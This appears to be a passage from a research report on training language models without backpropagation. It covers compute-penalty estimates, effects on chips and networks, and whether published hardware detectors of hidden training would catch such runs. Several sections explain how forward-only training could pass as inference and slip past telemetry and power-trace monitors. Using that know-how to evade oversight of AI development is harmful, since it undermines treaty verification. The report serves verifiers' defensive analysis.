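The population needed also depends on how the developer scores the copies. Earlier studies succeeded with a population of 1 when the score was the loss on correct answers, but often needed about 30 when each answer was scored only as right or wrong. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, ICML 2026) attributes most of this difference to the reward and to standardization.

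When rewards are only right or wrong, copies of a model can tie, and a tie provides no information for the update. If two copies answer a single question independently, they tie half the time when each is right half the time, and about 98% of the time when each is right 99% of the time. Larger batches make ties less common. Cho and Han derived a formula for the probability of a tie, and its predictions differed from measurements on Qwen models by 0.02 on average. They found that ties were not the main obstacle for models that were already capable.

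Standardization was a bigger problem. With two copies, the standardized scores are always +1 and −1 unless there is a tie, so 32 correct answers against 31 causes as large an update as 60 against 10. Small chance differences therefore change the model as much as real ones. When Cho and Han turned standardization off, a population of 2 improved the model on GSM8K and on a question-classification task, whereas the standardized version had collapsed or got worse. Ba and colleagues found that standardization gave higher rewards, but their main experiments used 32 copies. The two findings are compatible because a larger population gives a much better estimate of the normal spread of scores.

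Ba and colleagues also claim that larger models need smaller populations. After 300 updates on GSM8K, reducing the population from 64 to 16 lowered the average reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.005 for one with 1.5 billion and 0.003 for one with 3 billion. But the largest model already had a reward of almost 0.90 after 100 updates, which left little room for differences. Between updates 100 and 300, a population of 16 produced about 71% of the improvement that a population of 64 did at 1.5 billion parameters, and 76% at 3 billion. The smallest model clearly differed from the other two, because it got worse with a population of 16, but these results are weak evidence that the trend continues to much larger models.

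### The dispute over forgetting

Tuning a model for one task can damage its other abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If evolution strategies always caused it, they would be much less useful for improving a general-purpose model.

Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 Countdown problems and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy almost stopped rising after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy continued to fall and ended roughly 10% below its best level, while with GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy remained stable. After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the model's weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

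Ba and colleagues also found that evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far in their runs, but they did not find broad forgetting. After the models had trained on GSM8K, their average single-attempt accuracy on five other tasks changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points. Accuracy on the trained task stayed about the same when they reset the many small weight changes, which made up most of the movement, and kept only the larger ones. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to a small set of training examples.

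The update formula explains why the weights move so far. Standardized scores always have the same spread, so each update has about the same length whether the copies' scores differ for a good reason or by chance. With a population of N, a typical parameter changes by about α/√N per update, or 0.000044 with Ba and colleagues' settings. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so two passes in batches of 64 take about 230 updates. If the changes were random, they would add up to about 0.0007 per parameter. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 79% of the changes were smaller than 0.001, so most of the movement looks like a random walk. Ba and colleagues cite a similar explanation from Hoy and colleagues, random drift in directions that barely affect the reward.

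This drift would also explain why HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. A direction that has no effect on Countdown may still affect another task, and standardization keeps the updates at full length even when there is little left to learn. Drift could cause this decline without overfitting, although overfitting could make it worse.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show what caused the severe forgetting. They used different training tasks, numbers of examples and tests of other abilities. The GSM8K runs also ended at around 230 updates, while Abdi and colleagues continued to at least 500. Ba and colleagues did one longer run on about 40,000 harder problems, which works out at about 630 updates, and single-attempt accuracy on four unrelated tasks rose from 42.9% to 44.0%. Severe forgetting is therefore avoidable, at least in some settings.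 Repeating the Countdown experiment with thousands of problems instead of 200 would test whether the small training set caused it.

### Agreements that restrict post-training

Pretraining without backpropagation has so far taken far more compute and produced much worse models, which gives some protection to an agreement that restricts pretraining. An agreement that restricts post-training gets little such protection, because evolution strategies have come close to GRPO on several reasoning tasks with similar compute. They do this mostly by generating and checking answers, as an operator also does when testing a finished model.

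The amounts of compute are small too. If the 32 GPUs that tuned the 14-billion-parameter model were as fast as H100s, they could have performed at most about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations in 12 hours. This is below the approval threshold of 10²² operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and below the draft's higher cap on further training. Sixteen H100s, few enough to remain undeclared, could do the same work in a day. An operator could do post-training of this size with backpropagation as well, so an agreement meant to prevent it would need lower thresholds whatever the training method. The method matters more in a monitored data center, where an operator training without backpropagation could declare a long post-training run as inference.

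All these experiments started from models pretrained with backpropagation. Controls on pretraining would therefore still limit which models an operator could improve, although they would not affect models whose weights are already public. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters and mostly short problems with answers that a program can check. They do not show whether evolution strategies can match backpropagation in post-training much larger models, or on tasks that take many steps and are hard to score.

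## Estimates of the compute penalty at frontier scale

No published training run without backpropagation comes close to the size of a frontier model. The largest zeroth-order pretraining run with a reported loss, the 256-expert run by Chaubard and colleagues, took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used local learning in *SOLO* to pretrain Transformers with up to 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. They believe theirs is the first local-learning method to pretrain a language model with a billion or more parameters.

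A run of 10²⁶ operations would be more than 100,000 times as large as either of these. A laboratory may have tried a larger run without publishing it, but every estimate of the penalty for a frontier model is an extrapolation from much smaller runs.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations by the rule of 6. According to worst-case theory, zeroth-order training of that model would take about 330 billion times as much compute as backpropagation, a factor equal to a third of the number of parameters. Chaubard and colleagues similarly argue that the compute for one zeroth-order update grows with the square of the model's size, while backpropagation's grows only in proportion to it. This is because the number of random directions has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters to keep the error of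 the gradient estimate constant, and the computation for each direction grows in the same proportion.

The effective-dimension argument replaces the parameter count with r, which may be far smaller. If r is 1,000, the penalty is a few hundred. By the same formula, r would have to be below 90 to keep the penalty under 30, and below about 3,000 to keep it under 1,000. Values this low are plausible in fine-tuning, but none of the studies discussed so far measured r over a whole pretraining run.

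Another estimate starts from small pretraining experiments. Training Chaubard and colleagues' models with 8.4 million parameters without backpropagation took at least 14 times as much GPU time as training with it. If that factor grew in proportion to the parameter count, it would reach about 1.7 million for a model with a trillion parameters. The factor of 14 also leaves out the added cost of using a recurrent network instead of a Transformer, because the backpropagation baseline was recurrent too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that LSTMs, the type of recurrent network that Chaubard and colleagues used, needed 7.9 times as much compute as modern Transformers to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

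Zeroth-order methods can also train Transformers, but the result may be worse. Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, pretrained a 355-million-parameter Transformer with a two-point method like MeZO. Its loss stalled near 8.5, which is equivalent to choosing among about 4,900 equally likely tokens. AdamW got below 3.0, or about 20 tokens, in the same number of updates. The zeroth-order run made almost no progress after the first few thousand updates, so Ma and colleagues conclude that the gap is more than a constant-factor slowdown. With this setup, no finite increase in compute would bring the loss down to 3.0. A larger population might have prevented the stall, since Chaubard and colleagues' smaller models kept improving with 128 copies per update.

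Local learning gives both the lowest estimate and one of the highest. In SOLO, Yin and colleagues split a 24-layer Transformer into two or four modules and let no gradient pass between them. Each module except the last learns from a small added network, or head, that predicts the next token. Earlier methods gave each head its own output matrix, which converts the head's result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. SOLO instead gives all the heads a read-only copy of the final module's output matrix, so the earlier modules get some information about what the last one has learned.

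Yin and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model, trained as two modules, reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 21.57 on WikiText. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with backpropagation on the same amount of text reached 21.61. The larger model took about 1.5 times as much computation, and its extra head added another 11 to 13%, so the compute penalty was about 1.7. A similar comparison for their 1.3-billion-parameter modular model gives a penalty of about 1.3. However, each module still ran an ordinary backward pass through its twelve layers. With four modules, the penalty rises to between 2 and 2.5. Yin and colleagues did not try eight because the extra heads would have added 89% to the compute of their smallest model.

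Filipovich and colleagues' trend implies that the compute penalty for DFA grows sixfold with every tenfold increase in compute. If the trend continued from their largest run to 10²⁶ operations, the penalty would grow by a factor of about 50,000. This projection is very uncertain because it spans six orders of magnitude.

Much of the spread comes from how closely each method's updates follow the true gradient. In a small SOLO model, the cosine of the angle between the local gradient and the true one was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a two-point estimate in Ma and colleagues' 355-million-parameter model, it was about 0.00004, which matches the formula for a random direction. That formula holds for any gradient, so the match doesn't show whether the effective dimension is low. The penalty also depends on the starting point and the target, so one measured while a trained model learns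 a single task is weak evidence of the penalty for learning a language from random parameters.

| Basis of the estimate | Compute penalty | Main reason for doubt at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case theory, 1 trillion parameters | about 330 billion | real losses may be flat in most directions |
| Effective dimension of 1,000 | about 370 to 670 | r is unknown for pretraining |
| Zeroth-order pretraining, 8.4 million parameters | at least 14 | tiny models and high losses |
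| The same factor, scaled to 1 trillion parameters | about 1.7 million | assumes that r grows with the model |
| DFA | grows about 50,000-fold by 10²⁶ operations | long extrapolation from a narrow range |
| SOLO, two modules | about 1.3 to 1.7 | keeps a backward pass in each half |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 3 to 70 | starts from a trained model |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | near 1, sometimes higher | starts from a trained model |

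### A run of 10²⁶ operations

To express these penalties in chips and years, suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the Colossus 1 data center reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Sarkar and colleagues give the H100's peak speed as about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the assumed speed is about 40% of the peak. This is reasonable because Filipovich and colleagues put the utilization of the best large training runs at about 50%.

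The scenario assumes each accelerator draws 1.4 kW. NVIDIA rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, and the remaining roughly 0.1 kW allows for network equipment.

The 100,000 accelerators together do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so with backpropagation the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A penalty multiplies either the time or the number of chips:

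| Compute penalty | Time on 100,000 accelerators | Accelerators needed to finish in 29 days | Power for those accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 days | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| 30 | 2.4 years | 3 million | 4.2 GW |
| 1,000 | 79 years | 100 million | 140 GW |

No existing site could power 3 million of these accelerators. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle first as of November, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 MW. The largest planned site in the ranking, Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, should have about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size would still leave every existing site without enough power.

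This comparison overstates how prohibitive a penalty of 30 is, because newer chips do more work per watt than the H100. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that growth continued from Colossus 1's 100,000 H100-equivalents, one site would have 3 million around mid-2027. The operator could also use several sites, since copies of a model that share random seeds need to exchange only their scores. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Three million is about 15% of that total, a share that a large company or a government might control. The 100 million needed with a penalty of 1,000 would be about five times the total.

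### What could lower the penalty

Methods without a full backward pass need to store fewer intermediate results. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026), training a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 600 GB of memory with Adam and about 60 GB with a zeroth-order method. The operator can use the free memory to process more data at once and keep the chips busier, as Sarkar and colleagues did in post-training. Yin and colleagues did the same with a model split across eight GPUs and processed up to 1.44 times as much text per second as with the best backpropagation schedule they measured.

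In a large pretraining run, backpropagation already uses the chips fairly well, which limits how much better utilization could reduce the penalty. In the scenario, the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, so even perfect utilization would reduce the penalty only by a factor of 2.5. EGGROLL gained far more in its pretraining experiment, but its baseline was tiny and probably left most of the chip idle.

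Low-precision arithmetic reduces the penalty by a similar factor. An H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about twice its 16-bit speed. If zeroth-order training used 8-bit arithmetic at full utilization while backpropagation used 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, the effective penalty would fall by a factor of 5, from 30 to 6 or from 1,000 to 200. The real advantage would be smaller because backpropagation can also use 8-bit arithmetic, although Sarkar and colleagues note that this takes special care.

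Hardware built for inference could make each operation cheaper. Ma and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 8.5 GB of memory, well within the 24 GB of a typical inference card, whereas training it with AdamW took about eight times as much. They also cite a report by Cast AI, a cloud-management company, which found that GPUs in tens of thousands of production clusters were busy only 5% of the time on average. An operator with access to idle chips might accept a high compute penalty because the extra operations would cost little.

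Ma and colleagues used idle chips to supplement backpropagation. A training node computes exact gradients while the idle chips run forward passes to estimate how sharply the loss curves along each parameter. The training node uses these estimates to scale its steps. With this method, a 770-million-parameter model took 3.9 hours to reach the loss that AdamW reached after 20,000 steps and 7.5 hours. Each update required 1,024 forward passes on the idle chips, so the method saved time but not total compute. The result suggests that, in pretraining, loss values are more useful for assisting backpropagation than for replacing it.

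Better estimators would reduce the penalty directly. Kaya and Hashemi tested their variant of EGGROLL against the original in fourteen post-training settings, with equal time for each. The variant was significantly better in eleven and significantly worse in none, and it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 7.9 points more than the original did. They also tried correcting EGGROLL's bias and sampling error, but in language models the corrections' drawbacks outweighed their benefits. *Probe-Space Preconditioning* describes a method that adds one forward pass with unperturbed parameters to each update and uses it to give less weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. The paper reports better post-training results than earlier zeroth-order methods, with far fewer updates.

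These gains are useful but small compared with a penalty that grows with the parameter count. Better random directions alone can't cut the penalty from 1.7 million to 30, which would take a more than 50,000-fold improvement.

### Whether algorithmic progress would absorb the penalty

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less compute, so a compute penalty may only delay a forbidden run. If new algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, an operator facing a 30-fold penalty could match today's backpropagation in about three years, and one facing a 1,000-fold penalty could do so in a little over six.

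The usual reply is that most of this progress also helps backpropagation. Better training data or a better architecture reduces the compute both methods need, so the ratio between them stays about the same. Some advances may increase it. The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows with scale, and some researchers who train without backpropagation, including Chaubard and colleagues, chose recurrent models to save memory.

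The reply is convincing on whether zeroth-order training will catch up with backpropagation, but a verifier is concerned with whether an operator can reach the capability that an agreement is meant to prevent. If the agreement stops large training runs, the operator doesn't have to keep up with competitors who use backpropagation. Progress that helps both methods equally brings that capability closer, even if the penalty never changes. The penalty therefore delays the operator longest if algorithmic research also slows, and any fixed limit on operations gives less protection each year that research doesn't slow.

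### How large a penalty would still leave a dangerous run affordable

If an operator can perform B operations in the available time and the penalty is P, the result is equivalent to a backpropagation run of B/P operations. A run equivalent to D operations is therefore affordable if P is no more than B/D. In one year, 100,000 accelerators from the scenario perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The highest affordable penalties for one year of work are:

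| Accelerators | Equivalent of 10²⁴ operations | Equivalent of 10²⁵ | Equivalent of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 130 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 1,300 | 130 | 13 |
| 1 million | 13,000 | 1,300 | 130 |

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its ceiling at 10²⁴ operations. With a penalty of 1,000, the same 100,000 accelerators would need 79 years for the 10²⁶ run but about 290 days for the equivalent of a 10²⁴ run. A penalty large enough to make training a frontier model impractical can therefore leave a run that the treaty forbids feasible.

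The smaller run may also have a smaller penalty. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, and the model has a tenth as many parameters as the one in the 10²⁶ run. If the zeroth-order penalty is proportional to the parameter count, it falls tenfold, from 1.7 million to about 170,000. That is still far too high, because the run would take about 13 years on 1 million accelerators. But if the effective dimension stayed near 1,000 throughout pretraining, the penalty would be a few hundred, and 100,000 accelerators could finish the run within a year. Whether zeroth-order pretraining is feasible therefore depends mostly on the effective dimension, which nobody has measured at this scale.

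SOLO's compute penalty is low enough for almost every case in the table, but it still uses a backward pass. Evolution strategies need no backward pass, and using them for post-training on reasoning tasks is already feasible in a facility much smaller than any in the table.

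## What these methods do to chips and networks

An operator with enough extra compute to use these methods still has to run the training on chips that a verifier may be monitoring. Researchers who train without a backward pass have published figures on speed, memory and network traffic, mostly to show that their methods are efficient. The figures also indicate which signatures of ordinary training would disappear, although the researchers weren't studying detection. Most of them come from evolution strategies and two-point methods such as MeZO, which differ more from ordinary training than local learning does.

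### Computation

Sarkar and colleagues measured EGGROLL at up to 91% of the throughput of pure batch inference, in which a chip applies one model to many inputs at once. That is over a hundred times as fast as a standard evolution strategy with a large population. The speedup comes from arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, but its memory can move only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. It needs about 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, and with fewer than that, memory limits its speed. For a layer with m inputs and m outputs, a batch of B inputs and two bytes per number, the intensities are:

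- **Batch inference:** The chip performs 2Bm² operations. It reads the weights once for the whole batch (2m² bytes) and moves 4Bm bytes of inputs and outputs, so the intensity is Bm/(2B + m). At a width of 8,192, a batch of 324 is enough to reach 300.
- **Standard evolution strategy:** Each input needs its own perturbed weights, so the chip reads 2Bm² bytes of weights for the same number of operations. The intensity is m/(m + 2), which is always below 1. A larger population doesn't help, because every new copy brings its own weights. The chip runs at about a three-hundredth of its peak speed at best.
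- **EGGROLL:** All copies share the same weights, and each adds only two short lists of random numbers. A batch of 352 is enough to reach 300.

A standard evolution strategy can also use the chip well if each copy processes hundreds of inputs. This suits small populations, such as the 30 copies that Qiu and colleagues used.

The 91% figure comes from a favourable test. Sarkar and colleagues timed a linear model of width 8,192 on one GPU, not a full language model, and generated the random numbers in advance. Their main code generates them during the forward pass, which is slower. The test shows that the chip can do useful arithmetic at nearly the rate of inference, but Sarkar and colleagues didn't measure power.

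Training without backpropagation can also use the same software as inference. For Transformers, Sarkar and colleagues built EGGROLL on vLLM, an inference engine that can serve many customized versions of a model at once. A company could use the same feature to serve customers who each have their own small matrices added to the model. EGGROLL's forward passes are therefore very similar to a permitted commercial workload.

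MeZO is easier to distinguish from inference because each step sweeps through all the weights four times. The algorithm listed in *ZO2* (2025) shows two sweeps to shift the weights, one to restore them and one to update them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each sweep reads 16 GB and writes 16 GB, which takes at least 10 milliseconds on an H100. The gaps between forward passes should alternate between one sweep and three, because the restoration and update run directly before the first shift of the next step. The sweeps do little arithmetic, so power should dip in both gaps, as it does during an ordinary optimizer update.

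Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) timed one MeZO step on a model with 6.7 billion parameters in *Universally Empowering Zeroth-Order Optimization via Adaptive Layer-wise Sampling*. Generating the perturbations and changing the weights took about 46% of the time. Their own method, which changes only some layers at each step, trained 1.7 to 3 times as fast as existing methods. A verifier therefore can't assume that the gaps will always be this long.

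The gaps also take up a much smaller share of the time when the model writes long answers. Producing 1,000 tokens one at a time means reading the 16 GB of weights 1,000 times, which takes almost 5 seconds on an H100. Qiu and colleagues' method sweeps through the weights three times for each copy, to perturb them, restore them and apply that copy's share of the update. Together, these sweeps take about 0.03 seconds, plus the time to generate random numbers.

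### Memory

An evolution strategy can save as much memory as MeZO does, and for the same reasons. *ESSAM* (2026) reports the GPU memory used to fine-tune several models:

| Model | Evolution strategy | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.57 GB | 70.80 GB | 123.40 GB |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 19.85 GB | 212.88 GB | 314.40 GB |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 21.45 GB | 219.48 GB | 314.44 GB |

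The weights of the Llama model alone take up 16 GB. MeZO saves less memory over backpropagation if backpropagation stores less. *ElasticZO* (2025), a study of training on small devices, reports that MeZO needs half as much memory as backpropagation.

A training method that needs less memory may still use most of what is available. Sarkar and colleagues let vLLM use 90% of each GPU's memory so that it could work on many answers at once. A verifier who measured only memory use couldn't tell this training from a busy inference server. The more useful difference from backpropagation is that these methods don't accumulate layer inputs in memory during a forward pass and release them during a backward pass.

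These methods may still store some optimizer state. EGGROLL's integer pretraining run kept none, and neither did Qiu and colleagues. But Sarkar and colleagues used Adam when they fine-tuned models with 8-bit weights, and they stored its two running averages at two bytes per entry. For a model with 8 billion parameters, these averages would take up 32 GB, four times as much as the weights. Chaubard and colleagues also used Adam-style averages in their two-point pretraining runs.

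### Network traffic

The largest difference is in how much data the devices exchange. At two bytes per entry, the gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters is 16 GB. In a ring all-reduce, the devices send pieces of the gradient around a ring in two passes, the first to add up the contributions from every device and the second to distribute the sums. With many devices, each one sends almost 16 GB per pass, or about 32 GB per training step.

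Sharing a million scores of 4 bytes each takes about 4 MB, or 8,000 times less. Sarkar and colleagues' system for distributed pretraining reduces this further by recording only which copy in each pair did better and packing five results into one byte. A population of 1,048,576 then produces about 105 KB of results per update, however large the model is.

Two-point methods can exchange even less. In *Just One Byte (per gradient)* (2023), the machines share only the slopes they measure. In *SeedFlood* (2026), which works without a central server, they also share the random seeds.

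*DistZO2* (Wang, Xie and Wang, 2025) fine-tuned a 175-billion-parameter model on several GPUs. Each GPU measured the slope along the same direction on its own data, and an all-reduce averaged the slopes. This all-reduce carried a single number from each GPU, so a verifier who finds an all-reduce also has to check its size.

The difference matters for the bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart consider promising. A one-gigabit-per-second link takes more than four minutes to send 32 GB, but about 0.03 seconds to send 4 MB.

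In practice, the programs often send much more than the minimum. Sarkar and colleagues' version of EGGROLL for Transformers computes the update on one GPU and broadcasts all the new weights to the other copies. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 16 GB after every update. Qiu and colleagues also compute the update in one process and copy it to the other processes. When Chaubard and colleagues spread one model's evaluations over several GPUs, the GPUs combined their gradient estimates before each update, and each estimate had one entry per parameter.

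Ordinary reinforcement learning produces similar broadcasts, because the chips that generate answers need the latest weights. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that takes an average of 18.6 seconds to send about 260 GB of weights after every step. *Miles v0.1* (2026) reports that sending the weights of a trillion-parameter model takes almost a minute. An inference service loads weights when it starts or changes models, so regular broadcasts the size of the whole model would be strong evidence of training. Their absence would not rule out training, because each device can compute the update itself from the seeds and scores.

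Splitting a model that is too large for one device also creates traffic during the forward pass, as it does in inference. Sarkar and colleagues split each model over two or four GPUs within a server. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of width 4,096, and GPUs that share its layers usually combine their results twice per layer. With four GPUs, each sends about 0.8 MB per token, or 32 GB after about 41,000 tokens. Total traffic inside a server can therefore be as heavy without gradients as with them, but it grows with the number of tokens rather than the number of updates.

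### What a verifier could still see

An evolution strategy leaves several traces that ordinary inference doesn't have to leave. Some follow from the algorithm, and only a few come with published numbers:

| Trace | Evidence | Permitted work that could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| New weights after every generation of copies | follows from the algorithm | loading a new model, though much less often |
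| Devices wait until all scores are ready | follows from the algorithm | large batch jobs and tests |
| Many copies process the same data | reported: 65,536 copies per sequence in EGGROLL's pretraining run | sampling many answers to one question |
| Little output leaves the site | inferred: training needs only the scores | internal testing or filtering of text |
| Far more computation than backpropagation, at least in pretraining | reported: about 180 times the GPU-hours of EGGROLL's baseline | a large inference service |

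EGGROLL's update may not look like an ordinary optimizer update. Its large matrix multiplication takes about 2 operations per parameter for each copy, as much arithmetic as one copy's forward pass on one token. In the pretraining run, each copy processed 100 characters between updates, so the update added at most about 1% to the arithmetic.

This multiplication also keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. For a layer of width 8,192 and a population of 2,048, the chip performs about 1,400 operations per byte, above the H100's threshold of 300. EGGROLL's update may therefore produce a much smaller dip in power than the one Gargiulo and Kulp recorded, or none at all, unless the operator also uses Adam.

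Timing may be easier to observe. EGGROLL's Countdown run made 618 updates in 8 hours on one H200, or one about every 47 seconds. Reading and writing the 1.5-billion-parameter model's 3 GB of weights once takes just over a millisecond at the chip's full memory speed. A meter that takes ten readings per second could easily miss such a short event, while Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would record more than 10,000 samples in that time.

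Copies of the model that finish their answers early have to wait, because the next generation can't start until the last score is ready. This wait lasts longer than the update. If the operator doesn't fill the gap with other work, power should fall towards the end of each generation and rise again at the start of the next. An inference service avoids this pattern by starting new requests as soon as old ones finish. But ordinary reinforcement learning and a company's own tests can produce a similar pattern, so the pattern alone wouldn't prove that the weights had changed.

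Pretraining leaves a different pattern, because the copies score existing text and don't generate any. The chips would run dense forward passes for weeks without the slower, token-by-token phase that a chat service needs. At the speed of EGGROLL's earlier pretraining run, the largest population would also use only about 160 characters of new text per second. A verifier would have reason to question an operator who declared this as a chat service, but less reason if the operator said the chips were filtering documents.

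### The missing recordings

The predictions about power remain untested, because we have found no published power trace or profiler timeline of an evolution strategy or MeZO run on a GPU. The closest measurement is by Wang, Shen and colleagues, who report each phase's share of the time in a MeZO step but not its power.

Traces of ordinary training are much easier to find. *Chopper* (2025) divides profiler traces of Llama 3 8B training into forward, backward and optimizer phases. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) compares power traces from four types of NVIDIA GPU for full fine-tuning and two methods that train small added matrices. All three methods normally use backpropagation. *Perturbation-efficient Zeroth-order Optimization for Hardware-friendly On-device Training* (2025) analyses power for a zeroth-order method, but from switching activity in Vivado, a design tool for programmable chips.

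A small laboratory could make a first recording. Sarkar and colleagues have released EGGROLL's code, and their Countdown run used a single H200, the same type of chip that Gargiulo and Kulp measured.

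## Detectors tested on real and simulated hardware signals

Researchers have tested several detectors of AI training on signals from real or simulated hardware, but none of the tests included a training run without backpropagation. The published accuracies, some above 98%, therefore don't measure how well the detectors would recognize an evolution strategy or MeZO. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this kind of detection works only as long as training and inference have distinct signatures.

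Without a direct test on forward-only training, the best evidence of whether a detector would recognize it is the features the detector uses. Some features come from the backward pass or the exchange of gradients, so forward-only training wouldn't produce them. Others come from the optimizer update or a regular cycle and might remain.

### Slow counters on the chip

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters that NVIDIA GPUs report through their standard monitoring software: power, temperature, memory use, two clock speeds, how busy the GPU and its memory are, and traffic to and from the host computer. Rahman and Tajdari read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half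 of the training runs were disguised.

The detector computed 166 features from each 30-second window, such as the average power and how closely memory use resembled its value a few seconds earlier. A random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, then labelled the window. It labelled 98.2% of windows correctly but wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that contained no training. A day has 2,880 such windows, so a chip that did no training would cause about 88 false alarms a day at this rate. A verifier would have to use a stricter threshold or combine many windows before acting on an alarm.

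When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. New disguises were harder to detect. They grouped the disguises into 20 families and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. It detected 95.2% on average for the 18 families designed without knowledge of the classifier, and at least 99.6% for the four that used several GPUs. But it detected only 59.1% for one of the 18, and 42.6% for the hardest family, whose design used knowledge of an earlier classifier.

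All 20 families still train with backpropagation. Using a different learning algorithm changes the computation more than most disguises do, so the 95.2% average doesn't reliably indicate how well the classifier would perform on an evolution strategy.

Several of the features depend on how backpropagation uses memory. A training program allocates memory for stored layer inputs, gradients and usually Adam's running averages. Rahman and Tajdari therefore measured how much memory use grows in the first 30 seconds and how soon it levels off. MeZO and the simplest evolution strategies need little memory beyond the weights and the data they are processing, so they should look like inference on these features.

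Other features describe how regularly power and memory use rise and fall. These could reveal the generations of an evolution strategy, but the windows may be too short. EGGROLL's post-training run on Countdown made one update about every 47 seconds, so a 30-second window would not contain one full cycle.

The high detection rate for several GPUs also depends on gradients. Rahman and Tajdari write that their classifier learned to recognize the traffic that large training runs send over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. None of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could only have detected it indirectly, for example through its effects on power or utilization. Devices that exchange only scores would not cause these effects, although an evolution strategy that broadcasts all the new weights after each update might cause similar ones.

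An appendix to Rahman and Tajdari's paper comes closest to covering training without backpropagation. It describes 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, including nine "forward-only" runs of the image network ResNet-50. These runs keep the forward pass of training but omit the backward pass and the optimizer update, so the network doesn't learn. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved, could identify training by itself. It could not, because 101 of the 286 configurations fell within the range for training. An evolution strategy's forward passes would resemble the nine forward-only runs, which they count as non-training.

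### The optimizer update

Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe took 10 million samples per second, fast enough to record the separate phases of a training step. Their main collection has 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models (4 to 21 billion parameters) and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The detector is also a random forest. Most of its 30 features describe how the signal is distributed over different frequencies, and none depends on the signal's overall strength.

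A verifier could use a much slower probe. Nearly all of the signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second, and the phases of training differ most below 200. Reducing the sampling rate to about 38,000 samples per second lowered accuracy only from 96.6% to 94.6%.

For forward-only training, the choice of inference recordings matters most. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded dense forward passes at the training batch size, without token-by-token generation. This made the test demanding, because a model's training and inference recordings differed only in the task. But it also meant that the detector learned to label dense forward passes on large batches as inference. EGGROLL runs such passes during pretraining, and so does MeZO between its changes to the weights.

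Every training recording also contained at least one complete optimizer update. With an update every 47 seconds, only about one in nine five-second recordings would contain one. A verifier would have to record for longer or take many samples to find one.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it down, spread out its updates or mixed it with inference. In the four models for which they report the slowdown, the disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. They tested each disguise on a detector trained on the other three. For three of the disguises, the detector caught at least 99% of the recordings. The detection rate was lower and less certain (95% confidence interval 48 to 88%) for the fourth, which trained only small added matrices and ran a lot of inference in between.

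Adding a rule that detects the update directly raised this to at least 98%. The rule checks for a 20-millisecond stretch in which the signal falls well below its typical level and low frequencies dominate, so one short update is enough to identify a recording as training even if the rest of it is inference.

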